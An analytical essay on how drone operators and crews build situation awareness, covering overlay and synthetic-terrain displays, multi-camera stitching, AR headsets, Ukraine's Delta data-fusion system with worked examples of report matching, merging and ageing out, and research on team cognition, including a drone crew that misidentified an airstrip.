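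In *Adaptive synthetic vision*, Julier, Brown and colleagues (2006) propose software that changes and combines labels to make them easier to read. Such software could replace twelve labels in a car park with a single "12 vehicles" label. This would uncover most of the car park, but it could hide the fact that one of the twelve is the white pickup the crew is looking for. Julier and colleagues demonstrated their method on sample data. A test with operators would have to measure both how quickly they could read the screen and what they overlooked because labels were merged.

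### Live video inside synthetic terrain

Labels do little about the soda-straw view, because they can't mark anything outside the picture. Designers can address this by drawing the surrounding landscape around the picture.

Pilots have flown with computer-drawn landscapes for decades. Fox and colleagues describe a 1984 NASA study in which pilots on the ground landed HiMAT, an experimental aircraft released from a B-52 bomber. They could use either video from its nose camera or a computer-drawn view of the runway and surrounding dry lake bed, and reported that the drawn view compared well with the video. A dry lake bed is about the easiest landscape to draw because it is flat and almost empty. Fox and colleagues think that modern autopilots may have made such views less useful to pilots and that sensor operators now have more to gain from them.

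The Air Force laboratory developed a picture-in-picture display for sensor operators. It surrounds the live video with drawn terrain that continues the scene in the same perspective. When a road runs off the edge of the video, the operator can see in the drawn terrain where it leads before moving the camera.

Showing the surrounding ground on the same screen makes the video picture smaller. If the video fills the middle third of the screen in both directions, the whole screen shows nine times as much ground as the video alone, and the view widens from 175 metres to 525. But the video then has only 640 of the screen's 1,920 pixels across, so each pixel covers 27 centimetres of ground instead of 9. The operator can still follow a car at that resolution, but it is much harder to see what a person is carrying.

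An early experiment found that people located landmarks faster with the drawn border. In *'Picture-in-Picture' Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display*, Ruff, Lefebvre and colleagues (2007) then varied the size of the video picture and the registration error of the flags marking the landmarks. The border helped again, particularly when the video was more compressed, and Fox and colleagues report that it cut average designation time by 60 per cent.

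Misplaced flags also did less harm when the border was on, probably because the border shows the flag's surroundings. An operator looking for a flagged water tower beside a road junction can find the junction and then look for the tower, even if the flag is 50 metres off. In a narrow video with no border, the same error could put either the flag or the tower outside the picture.

A saving of 60 per cent is large, and it is some of the best evidence that redesigned displays help. But the operators were looking for landmarks, which a terrain database contains. The border can't help an operator find something that isn't in the database, such as a man who has just climbed over a wall. The experiment shows that the display helps operators point the camera, but a crew that already has the camera on its target may prefer the larger video.

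Another experiment, *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, found that people better understood the drone's position relative to the ground when terrain data supplemented the video.

#### One small screen for search parties

Goodrich's group had a practical reason to put everything on one screen, because a searcher in the mountains can't carry three monitors. Cooper and Goodrich chose a handheld computer with a 4-by-3-inch touch screen as the control unit. On it, they drew a three-dimensional map, with a small model of the drone above it and the live video laid over the ground that the camera was filming. The computer turned and stretched the video to fit the map. This lost some detail, but preliminary tests suggested that it was worth it.

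Cooper and Goodrich (2008), in *Towards Combining UAV and Sensor Operator Roles in UAV-Enabled Visual Search*, tested the idea in simulated searches. They first ran an informal trial of the traditional arrangement, with the flight map, the video and a second map for marking targets in separate windows. Five people watched recorded flights and marked every target they saw. Each flight had 10 visible targets, but participants made an average of 16.35 marks. They spotted the targets easily but often couldn't tell when they had already marked one.

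In the main experiment, 21 people steered a simulated drone while searching for 10 coloured spheres among 300 pyramids. They used four displays in turn. Three laid the video on the map and differed only in viewpoint: from behind the drone, from above with north at the top, or from above with the drone's heading at the top. The fourth showed the whole map from so far away that participants had to look for targets on a separate video monitor.

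With the separate monitor, people found fewer spheres, made more false marks and rated the task as harder. Those who froze a picture when they saw a target and then found that picture on the map did better than those who didn't, though still worse than with the other displays. This supports the designers' argument, because the frozen picture spared them some of the work of matching the video to the map.

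Two details weaken the result. The separate monitor measured only 5 inches, against 19 for the main screen, so its small picture may explain some of the difference. Repeated marks of the same target, which Cooper and Goodrich treat as a sign of poor awareness, were not significantly more common with the split display. The experiment gives good evidence that laying the video on the map helped people search, but weaker evidence that it helped them remember what they had already found.

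No single viewpoint was best for every search. Cooper and Goodrich conclude that the view from behind the drone probably suits a search that follows a trail of clues, while a map with north at the top probably suits a thorough search of an area. A display that offers only one of these views will therefore make some searches harder.

#### Old terrain and divided attention

The drawn landscape comes from stored data, so it can be out of date where the video isn't. It may show a bridge that a flood has washed away, or an empty field where people have since set up camp. The operator can notice a mismatch at the edge of the video, but farther out there is nothing to compare the drawing with. More realistic drawing makes such errors harder to notice, because a sharp satellite photograph around live video looks live as well.

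Designers can label the stored imagery with its date and make it look different from the video. Cooper and Goodrich chose satellite photographs because they show landmarks almost as they look in reality, but began to suspect that contour maps or artificially coloured maps would be better, though they hadn't tested this. An artificially coloured map would at least be hard to mistake for live video.

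Critics can also object that the drawn scene takes attention away from the live one. Anything new appears only in the video, and the operator misses it if they are studying the border. Cooper and Goodrich's drone flew at 12 metres a second and filmed a strip about 30 metres wide, so it covered 360 square metres of new ground every second. They estimated that a person could examine only about 200. An operator who looks at the border for three seconds misses more than 1,000 square metres of new ground, in addition to what they were already failing to examine.

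They propose storing the video and letting people examine it at their own pace, which would allow the drone to collect 80 per cent more imagery than if it slowed down for a live viewer. A delay of a few minutes may be acceptable in a search for a lost hiker, but a crew protecting a patrol needs to see the video immediately.

Operators can still fail to take in the map when the video is laid over it. In another of Cooper and Goodrich's informal trials, eight people used the integrated display to find targets during automatic flights, then tried to draw the drone's route. Their drawings looked almost random, although the flights consisted of only five straight lines. Having paper for notes helped them remember the turns, but not where the drone had been or how far it had flown. Cooper and Goodrich expected people to know the route better if they steered the drone themselves.

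### Joining and moving between several cameras

When several drones watch one area, each camera sends a separate small picture from its own angle. SkyStitch, a system for small surveillance drones, joins their videos into one moving panorama. Each drone finds distinctive points in its own video, such as the corner of a kerb. A ground computer then uses readings from the drones' flight controllers to help match the points that appear in two overlapping pictures. The software shifts, turns and stretches one picture so that the matching points line up, and then blends the two. A car that drives out of one drone's picture continues into the next in the same direction, so the operator doesn't have to find it again on another screen.

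The method works best on flat ground, because two cameras see anything tall from different sides. Suppose two drones hover at 120 metres, 60 metres apart, with a building 20 metres high between them. If the software treats the scene as flat, the two pictures disagree about the position of the roof by

20 m × 60 m ÷ (120 m − 20 m) = 12 m

The panorama may then show part of the roof twice or leave part of it out. Moving objects cause similar faults if one video lags the other. With a half-second lag, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is about 7 metres farther along in one picture, and may appear twice at the join or briefly disappear.

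Stitching also matches the pictures to each other, but not necessarily to the ground. A panorama with perfect joins can still be in the wrong place on the map, so it also needs registration if the crew wants coordinates from it.

A finished panorama may mislead searchers about how thoroughly the drones have searched. It can show that a camera passed over a hillside without showing how well or how often the camera saw the ground. If the camera covered half the hillside from far away and at a shallow angle, the searchers may cross off ground where a person could still be lying. Morse, Engh and Goodrich distinguish between seeing an area and seeing it well enough to detect what the searchers are looking for, which they call "see-ability". Their method registers the video to terrain and existing aerial pictures, so a map of the search can show the quality of the coverage as well as its extent.

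#### Perspective Control

Stitching only works when pictures overlap. When they don't, an operator usually has to choose a camera from a list or a wall of screens, then work out each time where that camera is and which way it points. The researcher Alexander Morison proposed an alternative called Perspective Control, in which the operator chooses a direction of view and the system handles the cameras.

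Morison describes every camera as a point from which someone can look in any direction on a surrounding sphere. The operator turns the camera to the desired view with a handheld input device that works in the same spherical coordinates, and can use the same device to move from one camera to another. The movement shows how the cameras are arranged, which someone switching from "camera 4" to "camera 9" would have to remember or look up.

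Morison built a working version with a network of indoor pan-and-tilt surveillance cameras and a 3D virtual model of the space, which shows that the method is practical with fixed cameras. Drones are harder because the cameras themselves move and the view an operator wants may not exist until an aircraft has flown there. A virtual model could fill the gap until then, but the operator would be looking at stored terrain that may be out of date.

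Animated transitions between drone cameras have a similar purpose. Lefebvre and colleagues found that the transitions they tested raised operators' ratings of their own awareness but not their scores on an awareness probe.

### Information beside the drone itself

Pilots who fly within sight of their drones also have to combine information from separate places. The law often requires them to watch the aircraft, but the video, map and battery level are on a tablet in their hands. Each time they look up, they have to find the distant drone and work out which way it is facing.

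An augmented-reality headset can draw this information in the pilot's view of the sky. In *SafeSpect*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2025) worked with professional pilots to design such a display for inspecting the walls of tall buildings. A ring marks the drone's position, an arrow shows its heading, and a vertical line shows the point on the ground below it. When the battery runs low, a coloured line shows the way home and whether there is enough power left to get there.

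The pilots who helped with the design rejected much of the researchers' first design. They found a battery gauge around the drone unnecessary and a display of its tilt more disturbing than helpful, and said that moving arrows for the wind were unclear. To limit clutter further, the final design switches between two views. During automatic flight, it shows mainly the video and the inspection route. The headset moves the video aside and shows the safety information if the drone loses its satellite position, comes too close to an obstacle or runs low on power, or if the pilot takes manual control.

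Xu and colleagues compared this adaptive display with a tablet and with a headset that showed everything at once. Fifteen people with some experience flying drones used all three in a virtual-reality simulation of a street in Singapore. They had to find 11 or 12 defects on a building while coping with wind, obstacles and areas without a satellite signal.

| Average result | Tablet | Headset showing everything | Adaptive headset |
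|---|---|---|---|
| Defects marked | 83.2% | 79.3% | 71.7% |
| Distance from planned route | 2.84 m | 2.84 m | 2.62 m |
| Workload (lower is better) | 5.40 | 4.47 | 4.13 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 17.47 | 21.40 | 24.07 |
| Self-rated performance, out of 7 | 4.20 | 5.40 | 5.73 |
| Access to safety information, out of 7 | 3.87 | 5.87 | 5.07 |

Compared with the tablet, the adaptive headset significantly lowered workload and raised self-rated awareness. The headset that showed everything did not significantly improve either, but it was the only one that made safety information significantly easier to access. Hiding information thus made the work feel easier but left pilots with somewhat less access to what they might need in an emergency.

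The pilots also thought they had performed better with both headsets, but they marked the most defects with the tablet. The difference between the tablet and the adaptive headset was little more than one defect per building, which could be due to chance. The awareness scores should also be interpreted cautiously, since a SART score can rise just because the task feels easier. Xu and colleagues decided against freezing the simulation to ask questions because the interruptions would have disturbed the flying.

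Some participants didn't trust the adaptive display to choose what to show them. One professional pilot complained, "When I want it to appear, it doesn't appear", and an amateur felt insecure when information was hidden. Another professional came to like the uncluttered view but said pilots have to trust the system to detect problems. He also objected to having the video fixed in front of his eyes because "It forces you to look at it." The video was harder to ignore in the headset than on a handheld screen, which is a drawback for a pilot who is supposed to be watching the drone.

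*SafeSpect* includes one of the few attempts to show registration error to the pilot. When the drone loses its satellite position, the ring and the arrow may be in the wrong place, so the headset draws a disc beneath the drone to show the uncertainty. An earlier version used a red cross, which pilots said distracted them too much from the aircraft. The disc fades as the uncertainty grows so that it won't hide the real drone, but this makes the warning faintest when the position is least reliable.

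## The case for letting software build the picture

Even the best display only helps with things somebody has already noticed. An overlay can label a bridge from stored data, but a person still has to spot the truck parked under it, and an army that flies thousands of drones can't put a person in front of every video. Advocates of data fusion want software to find objects in the video, calculate their positions, merge reports of the same object and put the results on a map, leaving people to check the findings and decide what to do about them.

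Their best example is Delta, the Ukrainian forces' digital map and the family of programs connected to it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* gives Delta's traffic in mid-2026 as more than 75,000 video streams a day and more than 8 million new map objects a month. If the average stream lasts an hour, which is a guess, about 3,100 are running at any moment, and assigning one person to watch each would take more than 9,000 people a day in eight-hour shifts. About three new map objects arrive every second.

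Advocates also want to save time. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* puts the time from an observer's sighting to the first artillery shot at 15 to 20 minutes or more when people coordinated by hand. A truck at 30 kilometres an hour drives 7.5 to 10 kilometres in 15 to 20 minutes. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes similar delays in his own army in an article for the Modern War Institute. A drone crew may report a vehicle's coordinates by voice or chat and send a screenshot to a staff section. Someone there enters the target in a command-post program, and someone then types it into the artillery's computer. Each step adds delay, and one wrong digit can shift the target's recorded location by a kilometre.

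### How Delta's parts fit together

Delta began as a map. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started building it in 2016 for soldiers fighting in Donbas, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. Soldiers open the map in a web browser or on a phone or tablet. They can filter it to show, for example, only trenches or only jamming stations, and their permissions determine which data they can see.

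Vezha, which means "tower", supplies the live video. Andreasen describes an operator with thirty feeds on one dashboard, chosen by unit and area from a much larger pool. Avengers, the detection software, scans connected video in the background, mainly for vehicles and military equipment, so it can find a tank in video that nobody is watching.

Mission Control tracks the drones' own flights. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 150,000 digital reports* explains that each crew enters its type of drone, route and mission, and afterwards the result. In 2024 the system was mainly a timetable. CSIS compares it to an Excel spreadsheet in which crews scheduled flights so that they wouldn't jam each other or compete for radio frequencies. An expanded version came into use in early 2026 and replaced two reports that had taken busy units several hours to fill in. Commanders from battalion level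 upwards can now see the data within minutes, according to the ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*.

These flight records could also help a commander judge whether an area without enemy symbols is empty or whether nobody has searched it.

Avengers' detections appear as symbols on the map only after a person has checked them. In Andreasen's example, the software flags a probable vehicle in another crew's video. A reviewer looks at the picture, classifies the object and publishes it on the map. The label should be only as specific as the evidence allows, so it may be "howitzer", "car" or just "unknown". Operators can also mark objects they spot in the live video themselves.

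Each symbol has a record that can hold a picture or video clip, the classification, the position and time, the source, the object's current status, any earlier observations and the name or handle of whoever reported it. Suppose a strike crew is about to send a drone at a howitzer. The crew can open the picture, see that it is 25 minutes old, and message the people who took it to ask whether the gun has moved. The next crew to see the gun adds its sighting to the same record. Andreasen considers these records more valuable than the map of symbols. A common complaint about shared maps is that a symbol hides the evidence for it, but users who have time to open the record can see that evidence.

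### Delta in late 2026

Delta is now standard equipment, and an order requires the defence forces to use it at every level, as Haladei reported in *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025). NATO Allied Command Transformation puts the number of users at more than 200,000. Use of the Mission Control module has grown especially fast. РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more than 1.8 million mission results for September 2026, compared with about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. Much of this growth probably came from units switching to the module from their old reports, so it doesn't show that drones flew nine times as many missions.

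The public figures for the detector, Avengers, date from 2025, when the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine stated in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* that it could identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video and needed 2.2 seconds to detect one item. The ministry was still using the 70 per cent figure in August 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the software has improved.

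It is also unclear how much of the video Avengers checks. In August the ministry put the figure at more than 100,000 streams a month, but 75,000 streams a day come to more than 2 million a month. If both figures count streams the same way, the software checks roughly one in twenty. They may not, since a single long flight could count as one stream or several.

Some counts from 2024 still circulate, such as 12,000 pieces of equipment detected a week and 4,000 objects a day identified in Vezha, but they are useful only as history. In 2024, troops were adding about 600,000 enemy objects a month to the map. The current 8 million may include other kinds of object, so the exact growth rate can't be calculated from these two numbers, but the volume has clearly risen a great deal.

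Foreign armies are only beginning to get access to Delta. Germany signed a letter of intent in November 2026 to use the system and help develop it. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026), Germany will not receive Ukraine's combat data, and the two countries still have to agree on the practical terms. In Allison's *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system* (2026), Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer of the ministry centre that builds Delta, said the first foreign country would receive it in 2027. He expected early users abroad to test the system rather than rely on it.

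Illia Malko, a Ukrainian drone intelligence operator, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) about Delta's importance in the war: "Without systems like this it is practically impossible to wage war today." CEPA's article also describes a 2025 exercise in Estonia to which ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta. The drone forces eliminated two battalions in a day. Andreasen describes an exercise in Germany in which a platoon-sized Ukrainian unit stopped a US armoured brigade.

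Neither exercise isolates the effect of the software. The Ukrainians also brought combat experience and well-practised crews, and in Germany they had authority to strike without waiting for a distant headquarters. Andreasen draws a mainly organisational lesson from the result. A fair test of Delta would compare the same crews with and without it, keeping their drones and authority the same.

### How software turns sightings into one picture

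Data fusion has five stages: detection, location, matching, merging and ageing out. *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a brief from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes Delta as fusing data from combat units, sensors, satellites and drones. In the more detailed accounts by CSIS and Andreasen, people do much of the combining. Staff at centres in eight cities bring together reports from drones, satellites, cameras and scouts, while analysts correct entries and add to an object's history. Delta is therefore better evidence for automatic detection and a shared record than for automatic merging. The standard mathematics of fusion shows what software could take over from these people and where it could go wrong.

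#### Detection and location

A detector learns from pictures in which people have marked the objects. Ukraine's defence ministry offers developers a set of 5 million such frames, with Delta as the main source. In each new frame, the trained software draws boxes around likely objects and gives each box a score. Its designers choose how high the score must be to alert a person. With a low threshold, the software catches more half-hidden vehicles but also flags more sheds and haystacks.

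The 70 per cent figure for Avengers doesn't cover these false alarms, although they determine how much work the reviewers have. Suppose each of the 75,000 daily streams produced one false alarm and a reviewer needed five seconds to dismiss it. Dismissing them all would take 104 hours a day, or 13 eight-hour shifts. Twenty false alarms per stream would take 260 shifts, still far fewer than the 9,000 needed to watch everything. A detector can therefore save much labour even if most of its alerts are wrong. The ministry estimates that AI can save analysts up to 90 per cent of their time at this stage.

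Next, the software uses registration to find the object's position on the map. It should store the likely error along with the position, because the matching stage depends on the error estimate.

#### Do two reports describe one vehicle?

Suppose two drone crews each report a truck, and the reported positions are 60 metres apart. They may have seen two trucks, or one truck with an error in each position. A standard test compares the distance between the reports with the size of their usual errors:

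test value = distance² ÷ (first error² + second error²)

Each error here is a standard error, the typical size of a mistake, measured separately along the east–west and north–south axes. If both reports concern the same truck, and their errors are independent and follow the usual bell-shaped curve, the value will be below 5.99 in 95 per cent of cases. With standard errors of 30 metres on each axis, the calculation is

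60² ÷ (30² + 30²) = 3,600 ÷ 1,800 = 2.0

This is well below the limit, so the reports may describe one truck. If both crews have better equipment, with errors of only 10 metres, the value is 3,600 ÷ 200, or 18, and there are probably two trucks.

| Standard errors of the two reports | Test value | How often reports of one truck would be at least 60 m apart | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m and 30 m | 2.0 | 37% | May be one truck |
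| 30 m and 10 m | 3.6 | 17% | May be one truck |
| 10 m and 10 m | 18 | 0.01% | Probably two trucks |

A low value doesn't prove there is only one truck. With 30-metre errors, any two reports less than about 104 metres apart will pass. In a convoy with 50 metres between trucks, a report of one truck could also match the two ahead of it and the two behind it. The software then needs other information, such as the vehicle's type or direction of travel. It can also match the whole convoy at once, so that each report goes to a different truck.

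Movement makes matching harder. Suppose the reports are 200 metres apart and a minute passed between them. For a parked truck with 30-metre errors, the test value is 22, which rules out a match. If the truck may have been moving, the software has to add the uncertainty about how far it went. With a standard error of 100 metres for the movement, the value is

200² ÷ (30² + 30² + 100²) = 40,000 ÷ 11,800 = 3.4

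The reports now match, but so would any others up to 266 metres apart. A crowded road may have many trucks within that distance.

If the software merges two trucks into one symbol, a crew that destroys one truck may think the road is clear. If it shows one truck as two symbols, someone may spend an hour searching for a truck that doesn't exist. Advocates can reply that people make the same mistakes and check far fewer possibilities. Two hundred reports in a battalion's area form 19,900 possible pairs, which a computer can test in a fraction of a second.

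#### Merging and false confirmation

Once the software has matched two reports, it averages their positions and gives more weight to the more accurate one. If both have 30-metre errors, the merged position lies halfway between them. Its error is smaller than either, because independent mistakes partly cancel:

30 m ÷ √2 ≈ 21 m

If two position reports are 60 metres apart and have errors of 30 and 10 metres, the merged position is 6 metres from the better report and has an error of about 9.5 metres, only slightly smaller than that of the better report alone.

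All of this assumes that the reports are independent. If one crew puts a truck on the map, and an officer who has seen the symbol reports the same truck again through another program, the system holds two copies of one report. Their average is the same position with the same 30-metre error, but software that treats them as separate sightings will give the error as 21 metres, a problem called false confirmation. With nine copies, the software would give an error of 10 metres while the true error was still 30.

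False confirmation can also make the matching test give the wrong result. Suppose another drone reports the truck 60 metres from the symbol, with a 10-metre error. The correct test value is 3.6, so the new report should match. Software that has counted the nine copies as independent will take the symbol's error to be 10 metres as well, get 18, and add a second truck to the map.

Reports are sometimes only partly independent. Two analysts who mark a truck on the same video may click on slightly different points, but they share any error in the camera's position or angle. If the camera contributes a standard error of 28 metres and the marking contributes 11 metres, each report has a standard error of about 30 metres. Averaging the two reports reduces this only to about 29 metres.

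An object's identity is subject to the same problem. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a tank or a decoy, and two analysts who are right 80 per cent of the time both call it a tank. If they judged it independently, the probability that it is a tank rises to

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

If the second analyst merely copied the first, it stays at 80 per cent.

Delta can end up with duplicate records of a target in several ways. Many people can watch the same stream in Vezha, and other programs, such as the artillery map Kropyva, exchange data with Delta. Ukraine also gives units credit for confirmed hits, and Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports extra incentives for reconnaissance units, so two units may both want to log the same target.

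Andreasen lists duplicate reports among the failures units should train for. A reviewer can catch some duplicates by checking the records behind the symbols for entries with the same source, time and picture. Software could make the same comparison and count both entries as one sighting. This comparison would fail if somebody had retyped the report without its original source.

#### Ageing out

A symbol on the map should eventually disappear if nobody sees the object again. According to CSIS, Delta keeps the underlying data permanently so that analysts can study how the battlefield has changed. Users therefore have to filter old objects out of the current view. At 8 million new objects a month, a map showing only the last day's entries would have about 270,000 symbols.

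One time limit can't suit every kind of object. A trench's symbol may stay useful on the map for months, while a moving truck's can be wrong within a minute. If the limit is too short, a tank parked under trees will vanish from the map while it is still there, and if the limit is too long, crews will waste flights on empty places. Andreasen warns that an out-of-date coordinate can send a drone to the wrong place even if the drone works perfectly.

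Software can do better by taking into account whether anyone has looked again. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a truck is still in place. A drone films the spot, and a detector that finds 70 per cent of vehicles reports nothing. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the truck is still there becomes

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 73%

A second empty look lowers the chance that the truck is still there to 45 per cent, and a third lowers it to 20 per cent. If a system removed the truck's symbol after one empty look, the truck would usually still be there. Even three looks may be too few, because the calculation assumes the looks are independent. If a tree hides the truck from above, all three looks could fail for the same reason.

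### Missed objects, jamming and deception

A detector that finds 70 per cent of vehicles misses three in ten. A second look would raise the share found to 91 per cent if the two looks were independent, but camouflage that defeats one look will often defeat the next. The published 70 per cent may already include repeated looks, because Euromaidan Press describes it as the share of unique pieces of equipment. In October 2025, developers were still working on detection in the dark.

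The practitioners mainly reply that the software provides a first look at video that would otherwise take people hours to watch or go unwatched. If nobody is watching a stream, finding 70 per cent of its vehicles is a large improvement. The argument is weaker for a stream that already has an attentive operator, who may search less carefully once they rely on the alerts. The missed 30 per cent may also matter more than its size suggests, because an enemy takes the most trouble to hide its most valuable equipment.

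If jamming shifts a drone's estimate of its own position by 200 metres, everything the drone reports will appear on the map 200 metres away from its true position, in the same direction. Suppose another drone has already reported five parked trucks. The jammed drone's reports of those trucks will fail the matching test, and the map will show ten trucks. An analyst may notice that the two groups have the same shape, or may correct the shift by matching a landmark in the video to a satellite photograph. Software can do both, but a test that compares only one pair of reports at a time will not detect that the groups have the same shape.

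Crews can also lose their connection to Delta. The system runs on servers abroad, which protects it from Russian missiles but leaves users dependent on the internet. CSIS credits Starlink, the satellite internet service, with easing this problem at the front. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology charity Dignitas Ukraine, told CEPA that Delta and Kropyva can both work offline, which she called a huge advantage. But an offline map can't show what other units have seen since the connection failed, and its symbols grow more out of date. Two disconnected units may also record the same vehicle separately, so the system has to match their reports when they reconnect. Andreasen wants units to practise this in advance.

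Decoys are harder to deal with because the sightings are accurate. Ten drones may film the same inflatable launcher from different angles and place it correctly, and their agreement will make it look more convincing. CSIS reports that Avengers can distinguish decoys from real targets but gives no success rate, and Andreasen still lists decoys and camouflage among the problems units must train for.

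Different kinds of sensor help more than extra cameras. An electronic warfare team may pick up a radio signal from a real launcher that an inflatable decoy would not send. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* notes that Ukraine also uses AI to process radar data, sound and intelligence reports. An enemy can put a transmitter inside each decoy, but this makes the decoys more expensive.

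Someone with a stolen account could put false objects directly on the map, and other users would see them immediately. Delta's defences include hardware security keys and the ability to revoke an account or wipe a device remotely. Every entry carries its author's name or handle, so investigators could also find everything the stolen account had added, but they could not undo a strike that had already taken place.

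Under the ministry's policy, a person makes the final decision to strike. Many experienced Ukrainian pilots also prefer to fly the last part of an attack by hand, although software can keep a drone on its target. Andreasen reports that they hit more often this way, partly because they notice when the automatic tracking has locked onto the wrong thing. A pilot who is still in control may also recognise a decoy at close range and break off the attack, if the video link lasts that long.

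## The case for treating awareness as the work of a crew

Even with Delta, crews message each other about targets and analysts correct the map. Some researchers argue that situation awareness comes mainly from exchanges like these. In their view, no person or screen has the whole picture, and a crew builds and updates it by talking, typing, pointing at maps and correcting one another. They therefore consider a new display useful only if it helps the crew do that.

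The size of a drone operation partly supports this argument. Mindell writes in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own* that running one combat air patrol, a group of four aircraft that can watch a target around the clock, takes more than 150 people. *24/7* (Elish, 2018) draws on fourteen months of fieldwork among people who conduct, plan or assess Air Force drone flights. Elish prefers the term "drone operations" to "drones", because "drones" draws attention to the aircraft and away from the people who keep it working.

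### What it means for a team to know something

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires. Under this definition, the pilot doesn't have to know everything the sensor operator knows, and a researcher can test each of them separately. Eduardo Salas and colleagues put more weight on members' shared understanding and the communication that produces it. *Improving Human Ground Control Performance in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes both definitions and combines elements of each.

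The theory of distributed cognition focuses even less on the individual. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it in the 1990s after watching navigators on a US Navy ship. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks and reported them by telephone, and others wrote them down and plotted them on a chart. Like Stanton, Hutchins studied the whole group and its instruments. Researchers who follow this approach trace a piece of information as it passes between people and changes form.

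*The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, Cullen's 2011 doctoral thesis at MIT, studies awareness as the work of a drone crew. Cullen, an Air Force fighter pilot, describes how crews spread over several sites "represent, transform, and propagate information". Suppose a soldier sees a man with a rifle on a roof and describes him over the radio. The intelligence coordinator turns the description into a map coordinate, the sensor operator turns the coordinate into a camera angle, and the pilot turns it into a new flight path. Each step can introduce an error, but it also gives another person a chance to notice an earlier one. Cullen traces what crews do not only to their tools but also to their trust in automation, their experience and skill, and their dealings with each other. If he is right, one crew can understand a situation much better than another crew with an identical control station.

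Nancy Cooke and colleagues later named a related theory "interactive team cognition". It holds that a team's thinking is an activity, consisting of the interaction between its members. Cooke's group had been working towards this idea in Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues (2004), *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control*. That report distinguishes collective measures, which combine members' individual scores, from holistic measures, which score the team as a unit and so include the effects of discussion.

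The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose a mission depends on ten facts. The pilot knows facts 1 to 4, the sensor operator 4 to 7 and the intelligence coordinator 7 to 10. Each would score 40 per cent alone, and there is no fact that all three know, but together they know all ten. If they pass on what they know when it matters, the crew can score 100 per cent on a test it takes together. Another crew with the same individual scores might keep quiet and do far worse, and a researcher with only those scores couldn't tell the two crews apart.

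An account based on individual minds predicts that a crew will perform worse if its members know less of what their jobs require. Interactive team cognition predicts that a crew can lose some of that knowledge and perform as well as before, because people ask for what they need. It also predicts that people who are used to working together will outperform strangers with the same test scores. These predictions partly overlap with Endsley's account. Her definition allows members to know different things, and if poor communication leaves someone without a fact they need, that also counts as poor awareness.

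### The missing ridge

*Using Ethnography for Understanding Team Decision-Making in a Time-Sensitive Military Setting* (Drury, 2005), a report for the research organisation MITRE, contains the best record of how one piece of information moved through a drone team. At a US military exercise, jets were about to drop live bombs on buildings beside an abandoned airstrip known as NorthTAC, and a Pioneer drone had to film the result. The drone's pilot, sensor operator and mission commander sat in a cramped shelter on a truck. Five people watched the same video in a tent about 30 feet away, where Drury took notes.

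At 3:28 in the afternoon, a master sergeant in the tent said that the airstrip on the screen looked like SouthTAC, not NorthTAC. NorthTAC lies at the foot of a ridge, and he couldn't see one. He was there to assess the exercise, so spotting this wasn't his job. He went to the map on the tent wall and pointed to the ridge. The lieutenant in charge of the tent's work compared the map, the video and the coordinates, and agreed with him. About a minute after the sergeant raised his doubt, both of them knew that the airstrip was SouthTAC and could explain why.

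It took much longer to reach the people flying the drone. A staff sergeant radioed the shelter but stopped after a few words. "They told me they are too busy to listen to me right now," she reported. The lieutenant then walked over to tell them. At 3:37 she was arguing with the sensor operator over a headset. The crew insisted they had the right airstrip and that the ridge was out of sight because the drone was directly above it. Back in the tent, the lieutenant said she didn't believe them.

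At 3:41 the video jumped to another airfield, with five small buildings at one end, because the crew had swung the camera north and zoomed in. By then the slow Pioneer couldn't have flown to NorthTAC in time, but its camera could see that far. Smoke from the first hit appeared at 3:45.

The people in the tent had the right answer 13 minutes before the crew acted on it, although both groups had been watching the same video. The delay came from who could get whose attention and from how firmly the crew believed its own explanation. An account of individual awareness can show that the master sergeant understood the scene and the sensor operator did not, but explaining the delay requires looking at what went on between them.

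Display designers can reasonably reply that a working map would probably have prevented the mistake. The crew normally relied on a moving map, but it was broken that day, so they were estimating the drone's position from its speed and heading, while reading kilometres off a wall map and nautical miles off the video. The drone had also drifted south while they were trying to recover a lost radio signal. But the map did fail, and it took a person who remembered the ridge to catch the error.

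This was one incident during a two-hour observation, and Drury took notes by hand because the military allowed no recording. Drury chose it because something had gone wrong. It shows in unusual detail how a correction can pass through a crew, but not how often crews need one.

### Users who repair their own systems

The people in the tent managed without the moving map. Other practitioners have improved the equipment themselves. In *Information Technology and Military Power*, Lindsay (2020) uses the term "information practice" for how military people actually use their technology during operations. Lindsay argues that breakdowns slow an organisation down but also prompt its members to improvise, and that some of these improvisations become lasting improvements.

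One of Lindsay's main examples is FalconView, a mapping program that grew out of flight-planning software that US Air Force pilots wrote on cheap personal computers. *Spiral Development in Wartime*, a set of slides by Hastert, an Air Force officer, explains how users added the Predator to the program. Staff in the air operations centre could watch the drone's video but had trouble telling where it was. The video signal already carried the coordinates of the aircraft and of the spot its camera was looking at, in the part used for closed captions. But only one or two computers in the centre displayed them, and Hastert complains that the information was stuck on the "Machine in the corner". Staff also had a three-dimensional view of the battlefield, but it ran on unfamiliar software and they could not use it to answer their basic questions: "Where's the Predator? What's it looking at?"

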